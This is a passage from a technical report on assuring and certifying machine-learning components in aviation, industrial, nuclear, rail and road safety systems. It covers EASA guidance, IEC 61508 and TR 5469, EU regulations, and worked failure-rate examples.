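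EASA also adds a level, called the constituent, between the system and its individual pieces of hardware and software. A constituent consists of the network and the ordinary software immediately around it. In the landing system, that could be a program that crops the image, the network that marks the corners of the runway, and a filter that rejects sudden jumps in the corners' positions.

The applicant first writes safety, security, performance and monitoring requirements for the constituent, as well as requirements for the data. The developers then collect, label and clean the images and divide them into three sets. Before training, they choose the type of network, the loss function and the acceptable levels of error and instability. Setting these levels early makes it harder to relax them once the results are known.

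The developers train candidate networks on the training set and compare them on the validation set. They then run the chosen network on the test set, which they have kept out of training. This test is the middle peak of the W. If the network does badly, they go back to the data or the training settings.

In the second valley, engineers remove the parts of the network used only for training and convert the rest into a form the aircraft's processor can run. They may also round the weights to fewer digits. Since rounding can change the network's outputs, EASA wants any such change verified along with the training. The engineers then repeat the tests with the converted network and also test it on the aircraft's hardware. Existing guidance does not fully cover this hardware. Graphics processors, for example, can schedule their operations in ways that are hard to predict, and EASA says they need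 their own guidance.

Finally, the applicant checks that the verification was complete. Every requirement needs a test, and the test data have to cover the whole operational design domain. Structural coverage is of no use for a neural network, so EASA expects the applicant to evaluate performance for all pairs of operating parameters instead.

Testing every pair of parameter values takes far less work than testing every combination. Ten parameters with four possible values each have about a million combinations, but only 720 pairs of values (45 pairs of parameters, times 16). Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 for one pair of values takes about 3,000 images without an error. Since each image counts towards 45 pairs, 48,000 well-chosen images could be enough for all of them, compared with 3 billion for every combination. However, a data set can cover every pair and still contain no image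 that combines low sun, a wet runway and worn markings.

### Operating conditions of the system and of the network

EASA distinguishes two sets of operating conditions. The operational domain applies to the whole system and describes the operation in terms a pilot would use, such as daylight approaches to paved runways. The operational design domain applies to the constituent and is more detailed, including properties of the camera image that a pilot would not list, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration.

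The ranges can also differ. Suppose the landing system is meant for visibility down to 3 kilometres, but the network works well only above 5. The developers can set the network's limit at 5 kilometres. Between 3 and 5 kilometres, the constituent then has to provide the runway's position by other means, perhaps from satellite navigation. Below 3 kilometres, the system cannot perform its function and has to alert the pilots and leave the aircraft in a safe condition.

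Developers occasionally train the network on a wider range of conditions than the aircraft will encounter. For example, they might include steeper approaches than the aircraft will ever fly, so that the steepest permitted approach is not at the edge of the training data.

Splitting the domain in this way exposes a gap that a single description could hide, because someone has to specify what happens when visibility is 4 kilometres. The system also has to detect when visibility drops below 5 kilometres. EASA considers this detection relatively simple for a few numerical inputs and much harder for images, for which it suggests the kind of out-of-distribution monitor described earlier.

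### What the data have to show

For each type of data, the applicant must state requirements for accuracy, resolution, labelling, origin and protection against corruption. Every image must be traceable to its source through each step of processing. The data sets must also be complete and representative. To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the space of operating parameters into boxes and counting the examples in each. It accepts that the assessment will usually need expert judgement as well, as MLEAP also found.

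The test set has the strictest requirements. For safety-related uses, it may not share any data points with the training and validation sets. Ideally, it consists of real recordings, with synthetic data for situations that are too dangerous to fly. EASA makes an exception for networks that replace an existing high-fidelity model. That model can generate all the test data, because its output is correct by definition.

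EASA warns that developers who correct a network after it fails its test may need a new test set, because they have used the old one to improve the network. Collecting new test data can be expensive and slow. For example, a team that spent a winter filming runways in snow may have to wait until the next winter to film more.

EASA suggests it could tolerate some overlap between training and test data for less critical uses. Exact copies have a modest effect. If a tenth of the test images come from the training set and the network gets them all right, a true error rate of 5 per cent will appear as 4.5 per cent. Near-copies from neighbouring video frames are harder to deal with because a simple check for duplicates will not find them.

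### Evidence of generalisation and robustness

EASA asks applicants for a generalisation bound. One formula it gives uses the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern a family of networks can fit. With n training examples, a VC dimension of d and confidence 1 − δ, the gap between the error rates in development and in operation is less than

√( (d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

A network with ten million weights typically has a VC dimension above ten million. Even with a VC dimension of ten million, a billion independent training images would only limit the gap between error on the training data and expected error on new data to 23 percentage points. EASA recognises this problem and accepts bounds from a large separate test set instead.

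Tests for robustness and the related property of stability cover both the training process and the finished network. Developers have to check whether training is stable, for example by repeating it with a different random start or with some of the labels changed. If ten repetitions give error rates between 1.0 and 1.2 per cent, the process is repeatable, but if the rates range from 1 to 6 per cent, the chosen network may have performed well by chance. Developers also add realistic camera noise to the finished network's input, across the whole operational design domain.

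Harder tests use fog and snow, images from outside the domain, and images deliberately altered to mislead the network. EASA also considers formal proofs promising here, despite the limits described earlier.

Much of EASA's process addresses the five hurdles that Bezzecchi and colleagues list. The data requirements make up for part of the missing specification, the pairs of parameters replace structural coverage, the tests of generalisation and robustness address unfamiliar inputs, and the second valley of the W deals with the move from laboratory to aircraft. Nothing in the process links individual weights to requirements, so an investigator cannot trace a missed runway to the weights responsible, although they can trace an image to the airport where it was taken.

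### AI levels and assurance levels

How much of this an applicant has to do depends on two classifications. One is the AI level, which describes how the system and a person share decisions and actions. Issue 02 has three main levels, and EASA (2026) also described a Level 0 in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026.

| AI level | What the system does | Authority of the person |
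|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | No direct interaction |
| 1A | Helps a person gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps a person decide, for example by suggesting a radio frequency | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically under a person's direction, for example by preparing the aircraft for landing | Full |
| 2B | Takes some decisions itself and shares out tasks, like a virtual co-pilot | Partial |
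| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can step in after an alert, like the supervisor of a drone fleet | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | None |

The landing system would be Level 1A if it only displayed the runway, and Level 2A if it flew the approach while the pilot watched and could override it. The level depends on the highest capability the system offers, even if pilots seldom use it. Higher levels mainly add objectives about the people who use the system. At Level 2, for instance, EASA expects trials with users to show that the system's representation of the situation matches their own understanding.

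The assurance level, rather than the AI level, indicates how dangerous a system is. A display at AI Level 1A can still be safety-critical if pilots act on what it shows. For aircraft equipment, assurance levels run from A down to D. Depending on the assurance level, an applicant must meet an objective with independent confirmation, must meet it without that confirmation, or may choose whether to meet it.

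For now, EASA will not accept learned components at levels A or B. It says that experience with the guidance is limited and that acceptable methods for some of the hardest objectives do not exist yet. EASA restricts unsupervised learning, in which a program looks for patterns in unlabelled data, to level D. It also rules out lowering the level of any item inside the constituent. Level C normally corresponds to "major" failure conditions, for which the target is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

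### The planned industry standard

Objectives specify what an applicant must demonstrate but leave much of the method open. EASA expects the joint committee's standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to fill in some of the detail. The committee missed its June 2026 target. In early December, EUROCAE's WG-114 still listed the document as a draft, with a committee meeting due on 7 December and a target of 31 December.

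The draft that SAE International and EUROCAE presented in August 2025 has much in common with Issue 02. It uses the same idea of a constituent and calls its process learning assurance. It applies to aircraft with and without a crew and to air traffic equipment. These are the main differences in scope:

| | EASA, Issue 02 | Draft ED-324/ARP6983 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level for aircraft equipment | C | C |
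| Highest software level for air traffic services (1 is strictest) | 3 | 2 |
| Unsupervised learning | Level D only | Not covered |
| Learning during operation | Not covered | Not covered |
| Human factors and information security | Included | Left to separate work |

The draft and Issue 02 therefore set the same limit for aircraft, but the draft's limit for air traffic control is one level higher. If the published standard keeps that higher limit, a supplier could follow the standard in full and still have a product that EASA will not accept under Issue 02.

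The table also shows that meeting the standard would cover only part of EASA's guidance, since an applicant would have to deal with human factors and security separately. EUROCAE plans reports on both by the end of 2026. By mid-2027, it also plans a study of what reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, would require.

### From guidance to European rules

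EASA has begun to turn the Concept Paper into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 for three months of comments. EASA describes the notice as containing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA's terms of reference for the work are based on Issue 02 of the Concept Paper, so applicants who have followed it should find much of the proposal familiar.

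The proposal is also similar in scope. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, with extensions to follow. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* adds that EASA would at first limit how critical the systems may be, and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service.

AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes NPA 2025-07 as the first of two stages. The whole task could eventually change the rules for aircrew, air traffic controllers, aerodromes and drone traffic. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, but at the end of May its *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* did not yet list one. In September, some seven months after the comment period ended, EASA still presented NPA 2025-07 as a proposal, so it had not yet led to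 a rule.

Meanwhile, the guidance has moved ahead of the rules. On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules and facts) and Level 3, where the person responsible may be elsewhere or not involved at all. In early December, the EASA consultation page still offered only the proposed version.

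Both extensions make learning assurance harder to apply. Learning assurance in Issue 02 relies heavily on labelled data that developers can collect, inspect and divide before training. In reinforcement learning, the program generates its own data, usually in a simulator, and that data depends on what the program has learned so far. The developers would therefore have to justify the simulator and the rewards as well as the data. Level 3 removes the pilot's constant supervision, which often keeps a failure from being catastrophic. In the safety assessment of the Daedalean traffic detector, failure to detect an aircraft on a collision course was rated hazardous with a pilot and catastrophic without one. A catastrophic rating normally requires level A, so the limit at level C would exclude such a system even with Level 3 guidance in place.

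### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It consists largely of principles and plans, with much less technical detail than the Concept Paper. The FAA intends to work within existing aviation rules, rely on industry standards where it can, and start with lower-risk applications. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. A regulator can examine a fixed network once, before approval, but would have to keep reassessing one that changes.

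The FAA's roadmap also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because this can blur who is responsible for it. EASA, by contrast, speaks of "human-AI teaming", though it concedes that its systems have no situation awareness and that it uses the term for ease of reading. The disagreement matters in practice at Level 2B. If a virtual co-pilot makes a wrong decision, calling it a team member should not distract investigators from the company that designed it. EASA holds that the human user remains accountable at Level 2, which puts a heavy burden on a pilot with only partial authority.

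The FAA plans to use industry standards, so the delay to ED-324/ARP6983 matters at least as much in the United States as in Europe. Until the standard is published, American applicants have to agree on their methods with the FAA through issue papers.

### Which functions are close to approval

EASA says it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product with features that the ordinary rules do not cover. These projects involve systems that support people such as pilots and air traffic controllers. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller from November 2025, lists the uses that the agency is considering. For aircraft, these include camera systems that guide landings or detect other traffic or an occupied runway. Other systems would find debris on runways or check that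 a drone's delivery pad is clear.

An early approval might go to a less ambitious system. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, an Aviation Week article published by March 2026, Dubois expected the first applications within twelve months. The first might be a runway overrun alerting system, followed by traffic detection. EASA's September 2026 review of its AI work mentions no approved product, but the review mostly lists publications, so the omission is only weak evidence that there was none.

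The expected order makes sense. An overrun alerting system warns the crew when the aircraft is likely to run off the end of the runway. Conventional versions calculate this from a few quantities, such as speed, height, position and runway length. If a learned version uses similar inputs, developers can check the limits of its domain directly, test it on a grid of cases, compare its outputs with a physical model of braking and perhaps prove some properties formally. None of this is possible for a system that must detect a distant helicopter occupying one pixel of a camera image.

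The level C limit is also a problem for traffic detection. In the Daedalean study, even the version that only advises pilots had one failure rated hazardous, which normally requires level B. An applicant would have to justify a milder rating, perhaps by arguing that the pilots' own lookout and the existing collision-avoidance equipment catch most of what the camera misses. That argument depends on how often all three miss the same aircraft, as they may when a small aircraft without a transponder flies against a bright sky.

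### Whether a disciplined process establishes a failure rate

An applicant could meet every objective in Issue 02 and still not know how often the component will fail. Meeting the objectives shows that the developers were careful about data, training and testing, but a carefully developed network can still miss one runway in fifty.

Regulators base their answer partly on long-standing aviation practice. EASA points out that safety assessments do not quantify the reliability of conventional software either. It requires that a learned component add no more risk than an equivalent traditional system would.

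This comparison has weaknesses. If nobody has measured the failure rate of the traditional software, the learned component has no figure to match. Learning assurance also lacks the long safety record of the conventional process, and a network's measured error rate is not zero.

When a safety assessment needs numbers, EASA asks applicants to use test results to estimate cautiously how often each type of failure will occur. Applicants measure the error rate, add a margin for generalisation, and work out how the surrounding software changes the resulting rate.

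Suppose, for illustration, that the landing system's network is wrong in 0.8 per cent of 10,000 test images. For a test set of this size, the simplest generalisation bound adds a margin of 1.2 percentage points, bringing the error rate to 2 per cent. Suppose also that the system misleads the pilot only if the network is wrong in all three of the images it takes just before the decision to land. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is 0.02³, or 8 × 10⁻⁶ per approach. With one approach per flight hour, the system meets the target of 10⁻⁵ for a major failure. But if whatever causes an error in the first image also causes errors in the next two, the probability could be as high as 2 per cent, which is 2,000 times the target.

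EASA reminds applicants that these error rates are averages, tells them to look for conditions in which errors are concentrated, and asks for proof that duplicated functions do not make the same mistakes. In a footnote, it acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation. EASA therefore requires the calculation in some cases although there is no settled method for doing it.

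The estimate also leaves out uncertainty due to missing knowledge, such as a training set without snow-covered runways. EASA separates this from uncertainty due to noise, such as a grainy image. Applicants have to assess the effects of noise on the system, with numbers if necessary, but they deal with missing knowledge through the process, by meeting the learning assurance objectives. A network can fail every time it encounters a condition missing from its training data, and the objection applies fully to this kind of uncertainty.

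In their presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE instead treat a network in service as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They add that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". On this view, a network that is wrong in 0.8 per cent of images is correct if its requirement allows 1 per cent. This is simple and fits existing certification practice, but the safety argument then depends entirely on the choice of threshold. Someone still has to show that a network that is wrong in 1 per cent of images would mislead few enough pilots.

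If an applicant cannot fully meet the objectives for learning assurance or explainability, EASA may require a further layer of protection, such as a monitor that switches to a conventional backup. EASA will not accept this layer as a substitute for the safety assessment. After approval, the manufacturer must record operational data and investigate when performance drifts towards thresholds it set in advance.

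The limit at level C does more to answer the objection than any of these measures. Supporting a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour with 95 per cent confidence takes 300,000 hours without a failure. No applicant will fly that many test hours, but 200 aircraft flying 1,500 hours each would do so in their first year of service. If the data recorders catch the failures and the network stays the same, the airlines will soon find out whether the process achieved the intended failure rate. Level C failures that occur before then should not normally kill anyone.

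EASA says it will revisit the limit once it has more experience. Experience at level C would show whether learning assurance is good enough for level C. The target for a catastrophic failure condition is 10⁻⁹. Supporting that target in the same way would take 3 billion hours, so the 200 aircraft would have to fly for 10,000 years without a failure.

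## Integrity levels in industrial, rail and nuclear control

Factories, railways and nuclear plants mostly grade safety functions by the four integrity levels of IEC 61508, or by a similar scale in a standard for their own industry. They do not use aviation's levels A to D. An integrity level combines a limit on hardware failures with a set of techniques for developing software, and a trained network fits neither part well.

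### What an integrity level covers

Suppose a mobile robot carries goods around a warehouse and has to stop when a person steps into its path. The hazard analysis requires integrity level 2, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours (10⁻⁶ per hour). Engineers add up the dangerous failure rates of the parts, which are 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for the camera, 3 × 10⁻⁷ for the processor and 1 × 10⁻⁷ for the relay that cuts the motor. The total is 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the hardware meets the limit.

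For software, IEC 61508 grades development techniques instead of setting a numerical target. At each level, a technique may be highly recommended, recommended, given no recommendation either way, or not recommended, and developers who omit a highly recommended technique must justify the omission. For example, testing every branch of the code is recommended at levels 1 and 2 and highly recommended at levels 3 and 4. Software developed in this way has a "systematic capability" of the corresponding level.

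If the robot's network overlooks one person in 1,000, and one person an hour steps into its path, the robot fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours on average, which is a thousand times the limit. The hardware calculation still gives 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so a supplier could truthfully sell the robot's computer as level 2 equipment. A note in the 2025 draft of the standard's next edition, which the British Standards Institution published for comment as *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, confirms that an integrity level can apply to the hardware whatever kind of algorithm runs on it. A buyer therefore needs to ask which part of the robot the level describes.

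Braband and Schäbe proposed a remedy in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They regard many learned models as statistical models, and want developers to set aside part of the random hardware failure allowance to cover the model's errors. In the warehouse example, the hardware leaves an allowance of 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for the network's errors. At one encounter an hour, demonstrating this with 95 per cent confidence takes 7.5 million encounters without a miss. A thousand robots working day and night would need about ten months to complete that many, with a conventional laser scanner protecting people in the meantime.

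This is a better treatment than leaving the network out of the calculation, and it shows how demanding level 2 is.

### Techniques that do not fit a trained model

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), technical report TR 5469, is the most detailed comparison of IEC 61508 with machine learning. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. An annex in the identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), goes through the software techniques of IEC 61508 one by one. The annex separates the software that runs a model, such as a matrix arithmetic library, from the model itself.

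| Technique | Software that runs the model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding standards and restricted programming languages | Applicable | Very difficult |
| Structural coverage | Applicable | Less informative, and the range of inputs is hard to cover |
| Formal proof | Possible for parts | Hardly possible for a whole application |
| Tracing safety requirements | Applicable | Sometimes difficult, because the requirement is hard to define |
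| Testing to estimate a failure probability | Applicable | Applicable |
| Fault trees and similar analyses | Applicable | Applicable, if they include the data |

Most of the techniques that don't work for machine-learning components examine how the program is written. For example, checking code for unstructured jumps teaches a reviewer nothing about a model's ten million weights. Techniques that examine only the model's behavior, without looking inside it, still work, so assessors have to rely more on testing.

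Some of the annex's judgments are questionable. For example, it calls "stateless" design, in which a program keeps no memory of earlier inputs, inappropriate for AI, but many image networks are stateless because they process each picture separately.

The annex also suggests a way to avoid defining a pedestrian. Existing standards for protective sensors describe person detection as measurements, for instance by requiring a certain number of pixels to return a distance within a stated tolerance. Such a requirement works for a warehouse robot that stops for anything in its path, but not for one that has to treat people differently from boxes.

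### Usage levels and technology classes

To decide which rules a learned component needs, TR 5469 classifies it in two ways. The usage level describes its role:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automated decisions possible |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system without automated decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | Used only to develop a function that can make automated decisions |
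| B2 | Used only to develop a function that makes no automated decisions |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it by adequate separation |

The technology class describes how well engineers can assure the component. In Class I, existing functional safety standards are enough. In Class II, they are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In Class III, no such methods are known.

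A trained model can still be Class I if it has a few learned parameters that engineers can analyse and verify. A deep network is more likely to be Class II or III, although the software libraries it uses may be Class I.

The two classifications together determine the recommendation:

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No known way to reduce the risk enough |
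| Level D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

Only at level D does the table allow a component to keep learning in operation.

The scheme is useful for sorting components, but it does not specify how much evidence is enough. The entry for Class II is an "appropriate set of requirements" at every usage level from A1 to C. Neither scale includes the integrity level, so a person detector is A1 whether the hazard analysis requires level 1 or level 3. Since Class II requires methods that achieve the *necessary* risk reduction, the same network could reasonably be Class II at level 1 and Class III at level 3.

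Developers of a Class II component work through three stages: acquiring data, training the model and producing outputs. For each stage they list desirable properties, such as robustness, then choose methods and acceptance criteria. In an automotive example in TR 5469, two people label each image independently and a third labels a random 10 per cent. The example gives no acceptable miss rate.

Another annex sets out the evidence needed for low, medium and high robustness requirements. For low requirements, developers use measures such as cross-validation, in which they repeatedly train on part of the data and test on the rest. Medium requirements add training on deliberately altered images, and high requirements add formal analysis of how much an input can change before the output changes. For camera images, this analysis can usually cover only tiny changes to particular images.

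### Back-ups, limiters and redundant networks

TR 5469 favours an architecture that tolerates failures over relying only on a better model. It describes three main arrangements: a monitor that can switch to a conventional back-up, a supervisor that confines the learned component to safe actions, and several networks that vote.

The supervisor is the most promising option for a learned controller, but its limits need careful design. Suppose a learned controller sets the speed of a warehouse truck, which brakes at 1 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds. If the limiter enforces one fixed maximum speed and the truck must always be able to stop within a metre, that maximum is 1.1 m/s. The truck can then go no faster even in empty aisles, however good the controller is. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can leave a learned component merely imitating its limiter.

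A limiter that measures the free distance ahead can allow 2.5 m/s when there are 4 metres free. It cannot simply reject dangerous commands when they arrive, however, because a moving truck takes time to respond. Engineers can instead use a barrier function, a formula that stays positive as long as the truck can still stop. With distance d in metres and speed v in metres per second, a suitable formula is

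d − 0.3v − v²/2.

The limiter begins braking before the value reaches zero, and until then it allows any command from the controller. Engineers can verify the limiter with conventional methods, but the guarantee also depends on the distance sensor, the brakes and the floor. For example, the formula is wrong if a wet floor halves the braking force.

For voting networks, TR 5469 suggests using different development teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware. It also suggests using simulation to demonstrate that redundant networks have no common cause of failure. Simulation can reveal such a cause, but it can hardly prove that none exists.

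### Three cases

A learned person detector that stops a robot is at level A1, because it is part of the safety function and its output triggers the stop automatically. TR 5469 works through a similar example, in which cameras on a warehouse robot feed a network that estimates the distance of every point in view, and ordinary software stops the motor if something is too close. TR 5469 rates the network A1 and Class II.

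That network only has to measure distance, so engineers can check its output against a ruler or laser measurement. A detector that must recognise people is harder to specify, and its Class II rating would be harder to defend at the same integrity level. In either case, the rating means that developers can identify suitable methods, but they still have to apply them and meet the target. A more conservative design leaves the stop to a light barrier. *AI at work*, a 2021 review of technical standards, found that an earlier international report on trustworthy AI offered only such classic safeguards for safety-critical functions.

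A learned controller behind a conventional limiter may be at level C or D, and the difference matters a great deal if the controller is Class III. In TR 5469, an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act is an example of level C. Suppose the limiter fails on one demand in 1,000. If the controller needs correcting once a year, a dangerous command gets through about once in 1,000 years. If a retrained controller needs correcting 100 times a year, one gets through about every ten years, even though the limiter is unchanged.

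To justify level D, engineers would have to show that the controller cannot disable the limiter, for example by using up the limiter's computing time. They would probably also have to design the limiter to be safe enough however often the controller makes it intervene. This is expensive, but it would let the controller use almost any learning method.

A learned design tool is at level B1 if it helps develop a function that makes automated decisions, such as the robot's stop. The assurance it needs depends on what it produces. If it writes ordinary code for the limiter, engineers can trace, review and test that code as if a person had written it. If it produces the weights of a network that runs in the robot, that network is a learned component and needs its own rating at A1. A tool that selects tests poses a subtler risk, because it can leave a fault undetected by never choosing the test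 that would reveal it.

IEC 61508 already covers such tools. The draft of its next software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), has a mandatory annex on establishing confidence in development tools, with steps for planning their use, classifying them and qualifying them.

### TS 22440 and the next edition of IEC 61508

The planned successor to TR 5469, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* explains that specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing it in a joint working group. The project began as a single document and now has three parts:

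| Part | Content | Known progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements | Registered as a separate project on 6 May 2024 |
| 2 | Guidance | Germany's standards body opened a project for national adoption on 26 February 2025 |
| 3 | Examples of application | Committee draft, with comments closed in April 2026 |

DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project notice for Part 1, states that developers are to use Part 1 together with the functional safety standards that apply to their product. Part 1 covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safeguards around AI, and AI as a development tool. The comment period for Part 3 ended on 10 April according to IEC and on 11 April according to ISO/IEC. In June 2026, Part 3 was still at the comment stage, with several steps left before publication.

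The timing matters because the third edition of IEC 61508 is due to refer to TS 22440. In the 2025 draft, the general part applies by itself to Class I software, but applies to Class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It makes no such provision for Class III. The draft of the software part, BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, is less clear because its scope mentions all three classes without stating the condition about TS 22440.

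Voting on the final text of the general part of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC, which lists the clarification on AI among the main changes. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, and the 2010 edition remains in force until then. If the new edition appears before TS 22440, a developer with a Class II network will have a standard that depends on unpublished requirements.

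### When EU law requires an outside assessor

Most machine manufacturers in the European Union can assess their own products. Following IEC 61508 can support their assessments, but *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability and Safety of Critical Infrastructures* noted in 2022 that it was not a harmonised European standard, so following it did not give a product a legal presumption of conformity.

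The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, removes the option of self-assessment for some learned safety functions. An independent assessor, called a notified body, must examine safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", even if the manufacturer follows a harmonised standard. The same rule covers machines with such systems built in, but the assessor examines only those systems.

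The Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. The term could cover only components that keep learning after sale, which would exclude the frozen network in the warehouse robot, or it could cover any safety function whose behaviour came from training. The wording favours the narrow reading, since a frozen network does not evolve, but the broad reading fits the rule's purpose better because a frozen network is as opaque and as dependent on its data as one that keeps learning. A manufacturer who takes the narrow view risks having to repeat the assessment.

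The Regulation also requires self-evolving control systems to keep the machine within its defined task and space, record data on safety-related decisions, and allow people to correct the machine at any time. A well-designed limiter would help meet the first requirement, but none of the three specifies a failure rate.

The AI Act builds on such product laws. As adopted in 2024, it treats a learned safety component as high-risk if a listed law covers the product containing the component and requires an outside assessment of that product. The dispute over "self-evolving" therefore carried over into the AI Act. High-risk systems need risk management, suitable data, logs, technical documentation, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy and robustness. The Act leaves the required accuracy to the manufacturer and to standards.

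The AI Act's requirements for AI in products were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 August 2028. Their agreement would also move the date for the separate list of high-risk uses, which includes safety components in electricity, gas and water supply, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Machinery would follow AI requirements added to the Machinery Regulation instead of the AI Act directly. The January 2027 date is therefore the one to plan for with the warehouse robot.

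The limiter can also affect how the law classifies the learned controller. If conventional equipment performs the whole safety function, the learned controller does not bring the machine onto the Machinery Regulation's list. The AI Act's original definition of a safety component is wider because it includes components whose failure endangers people. Whether that definition covers the controller depends on whether the limiter prevents a controller failure from endangering people.

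### Nuclear regulators and the consequences of failure

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. Its principles are not binding, and it sets no failure probability or integrity level that developers may claim for an AI component. The regulators want developers to start from established nuclear engineering principles and to consider how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the system has.

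A program that helps staff sort maintenance reports therefore needs much less evidence than one that moves control rods. For more significant uses, the paper focuses on the system's architecture, the people who work with it, how data and models are managed throughout their life, and the documentation that supports the safety case. It favours designs that keep the plant safe when the AI fails.

Engineers assessed the computer-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British reactor that began operating in 1995, against a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴ per demand. The plant has a second protection system that uses simpler technology. To support the same failure probability for a learned protection system by testing alone, engineers would need to run 30,000 representative demands without a failure.

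Running 30,000 tests is feasible on a simulator. Reactor protection uses a modest number of temperatures, pressures and flows, which are much easier to simulate realistically than a street scene. But serious reactor accidents are so rare that there are few real demands to compare with the simulated ones, so an error in the simulator's physics could go unnoticed and would affect every test.

### Obstacle detection for driverless trains

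Automatic metros usually run on protected tracks, where fences and platform doors keep people away. On an open regional line, a driverless train needs a system to detect the obstacles a driver would watch for. The German research project safe.trAIn, led by Siemens Mobility and funded by the federal government from 2022, studied how to assure learned obstacle detection for such a train.

The project aimed to develop methods and a safety case, and did not grant or obtain permission to carry passengers. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance of ML-based Systems in the Railway Domain* (2023), by Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, describes a process that links each new version of the model to its data, its tests and an updated safety argument. The process requires much the same kind of evidence as AMLAS, but it has to feed into the existing railway approval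 system, which has its own integrity levels.

European railway rules allow a company to justify a new system by following recognised codes of practice, by comparing it with a similar system already in use, or by estimating the risk explicitly. No code of practice settles how to approve a learned obstacle detector. Explicit estimation can lead to targets as strict as 10⁻⁹ per hour for failures that could kill many people, and testing cannot show that a system meets such a target. Comparing the detector with a human driver is more feasible. TR 5469 lists a comparative criterion, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces.

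A train driver's performance is an easier standard to meet than it may seem, and an obstacle detector might match it without spotting people early enough for the train to stop. A train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 0.8 m/s² needs more than 1.2 kilometres to stop, so a driver who sees a person 400 metres ahead can sound the horn and slow down but cannot stop in time. To compare a detector with drivers, researchers need to know how often drivers overlook obstacles, but railways have had little reason to record the near misses needed to work this out.

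Suitable images are scarce too. OSDaR23, a public set of German railway recordings released in 2023, contains about 204,000 labels but only 45 sequences. Even if each sequence were an independent encounter with an obstacle and a detector missed none of them, testers could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that it misses fewer than about 6.5 per cent of obstacles.

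## Road vehicles and the absence of unreasonable risk

Railway engineers can compare an obstacle detector with the driver it replaces. The rules for automated cars make a similar comparison, but most start by requiring that the vehicle be free from unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 defines this as risk that people would judge unacceptable in a given context by society's moral standards. The definition contains no number, and it leaves room for matters that a failure rate omits, such as whether the manufacturer knew of a fault and could have repaired it, or whether the danger falls mainly on one group of people.

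*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, as first adopted, defines unreasonable risk as overall risk above that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as a possible criterion, based on European accident data, but manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it.

In the United States, the statutory definition of motor vehicle safety refers to unreasonable risk. In comments to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Consumer Reports (2026) points out that the agency applies the phrase mainly when it investigates defects, after the vehicles are on the road.

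### Three vehicles and three tests

The same vehicle can pass or fail depending on whether the test is a fixed rate, a comparison with human drivers or a judgement of unreasonable risk. In the invented cases below, the fixed limit is the EU's indicative figure, which equals 10 deaths per 100 million hours. The death rate for human drivers in the city is RAND's American rate, converted to an hourly rate at 25 miles per hour.

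| Vehicle | Deaths per 100 million hours | Deaths with human drivers on the same service | Meets the fixed limit | Safer than human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City taxi A | 8 | 27 | Yes | Yes |
| City taxi B | 20 | 27 | No | Yes |
| Campus shuttle | 8 | 4 | Yes | No |

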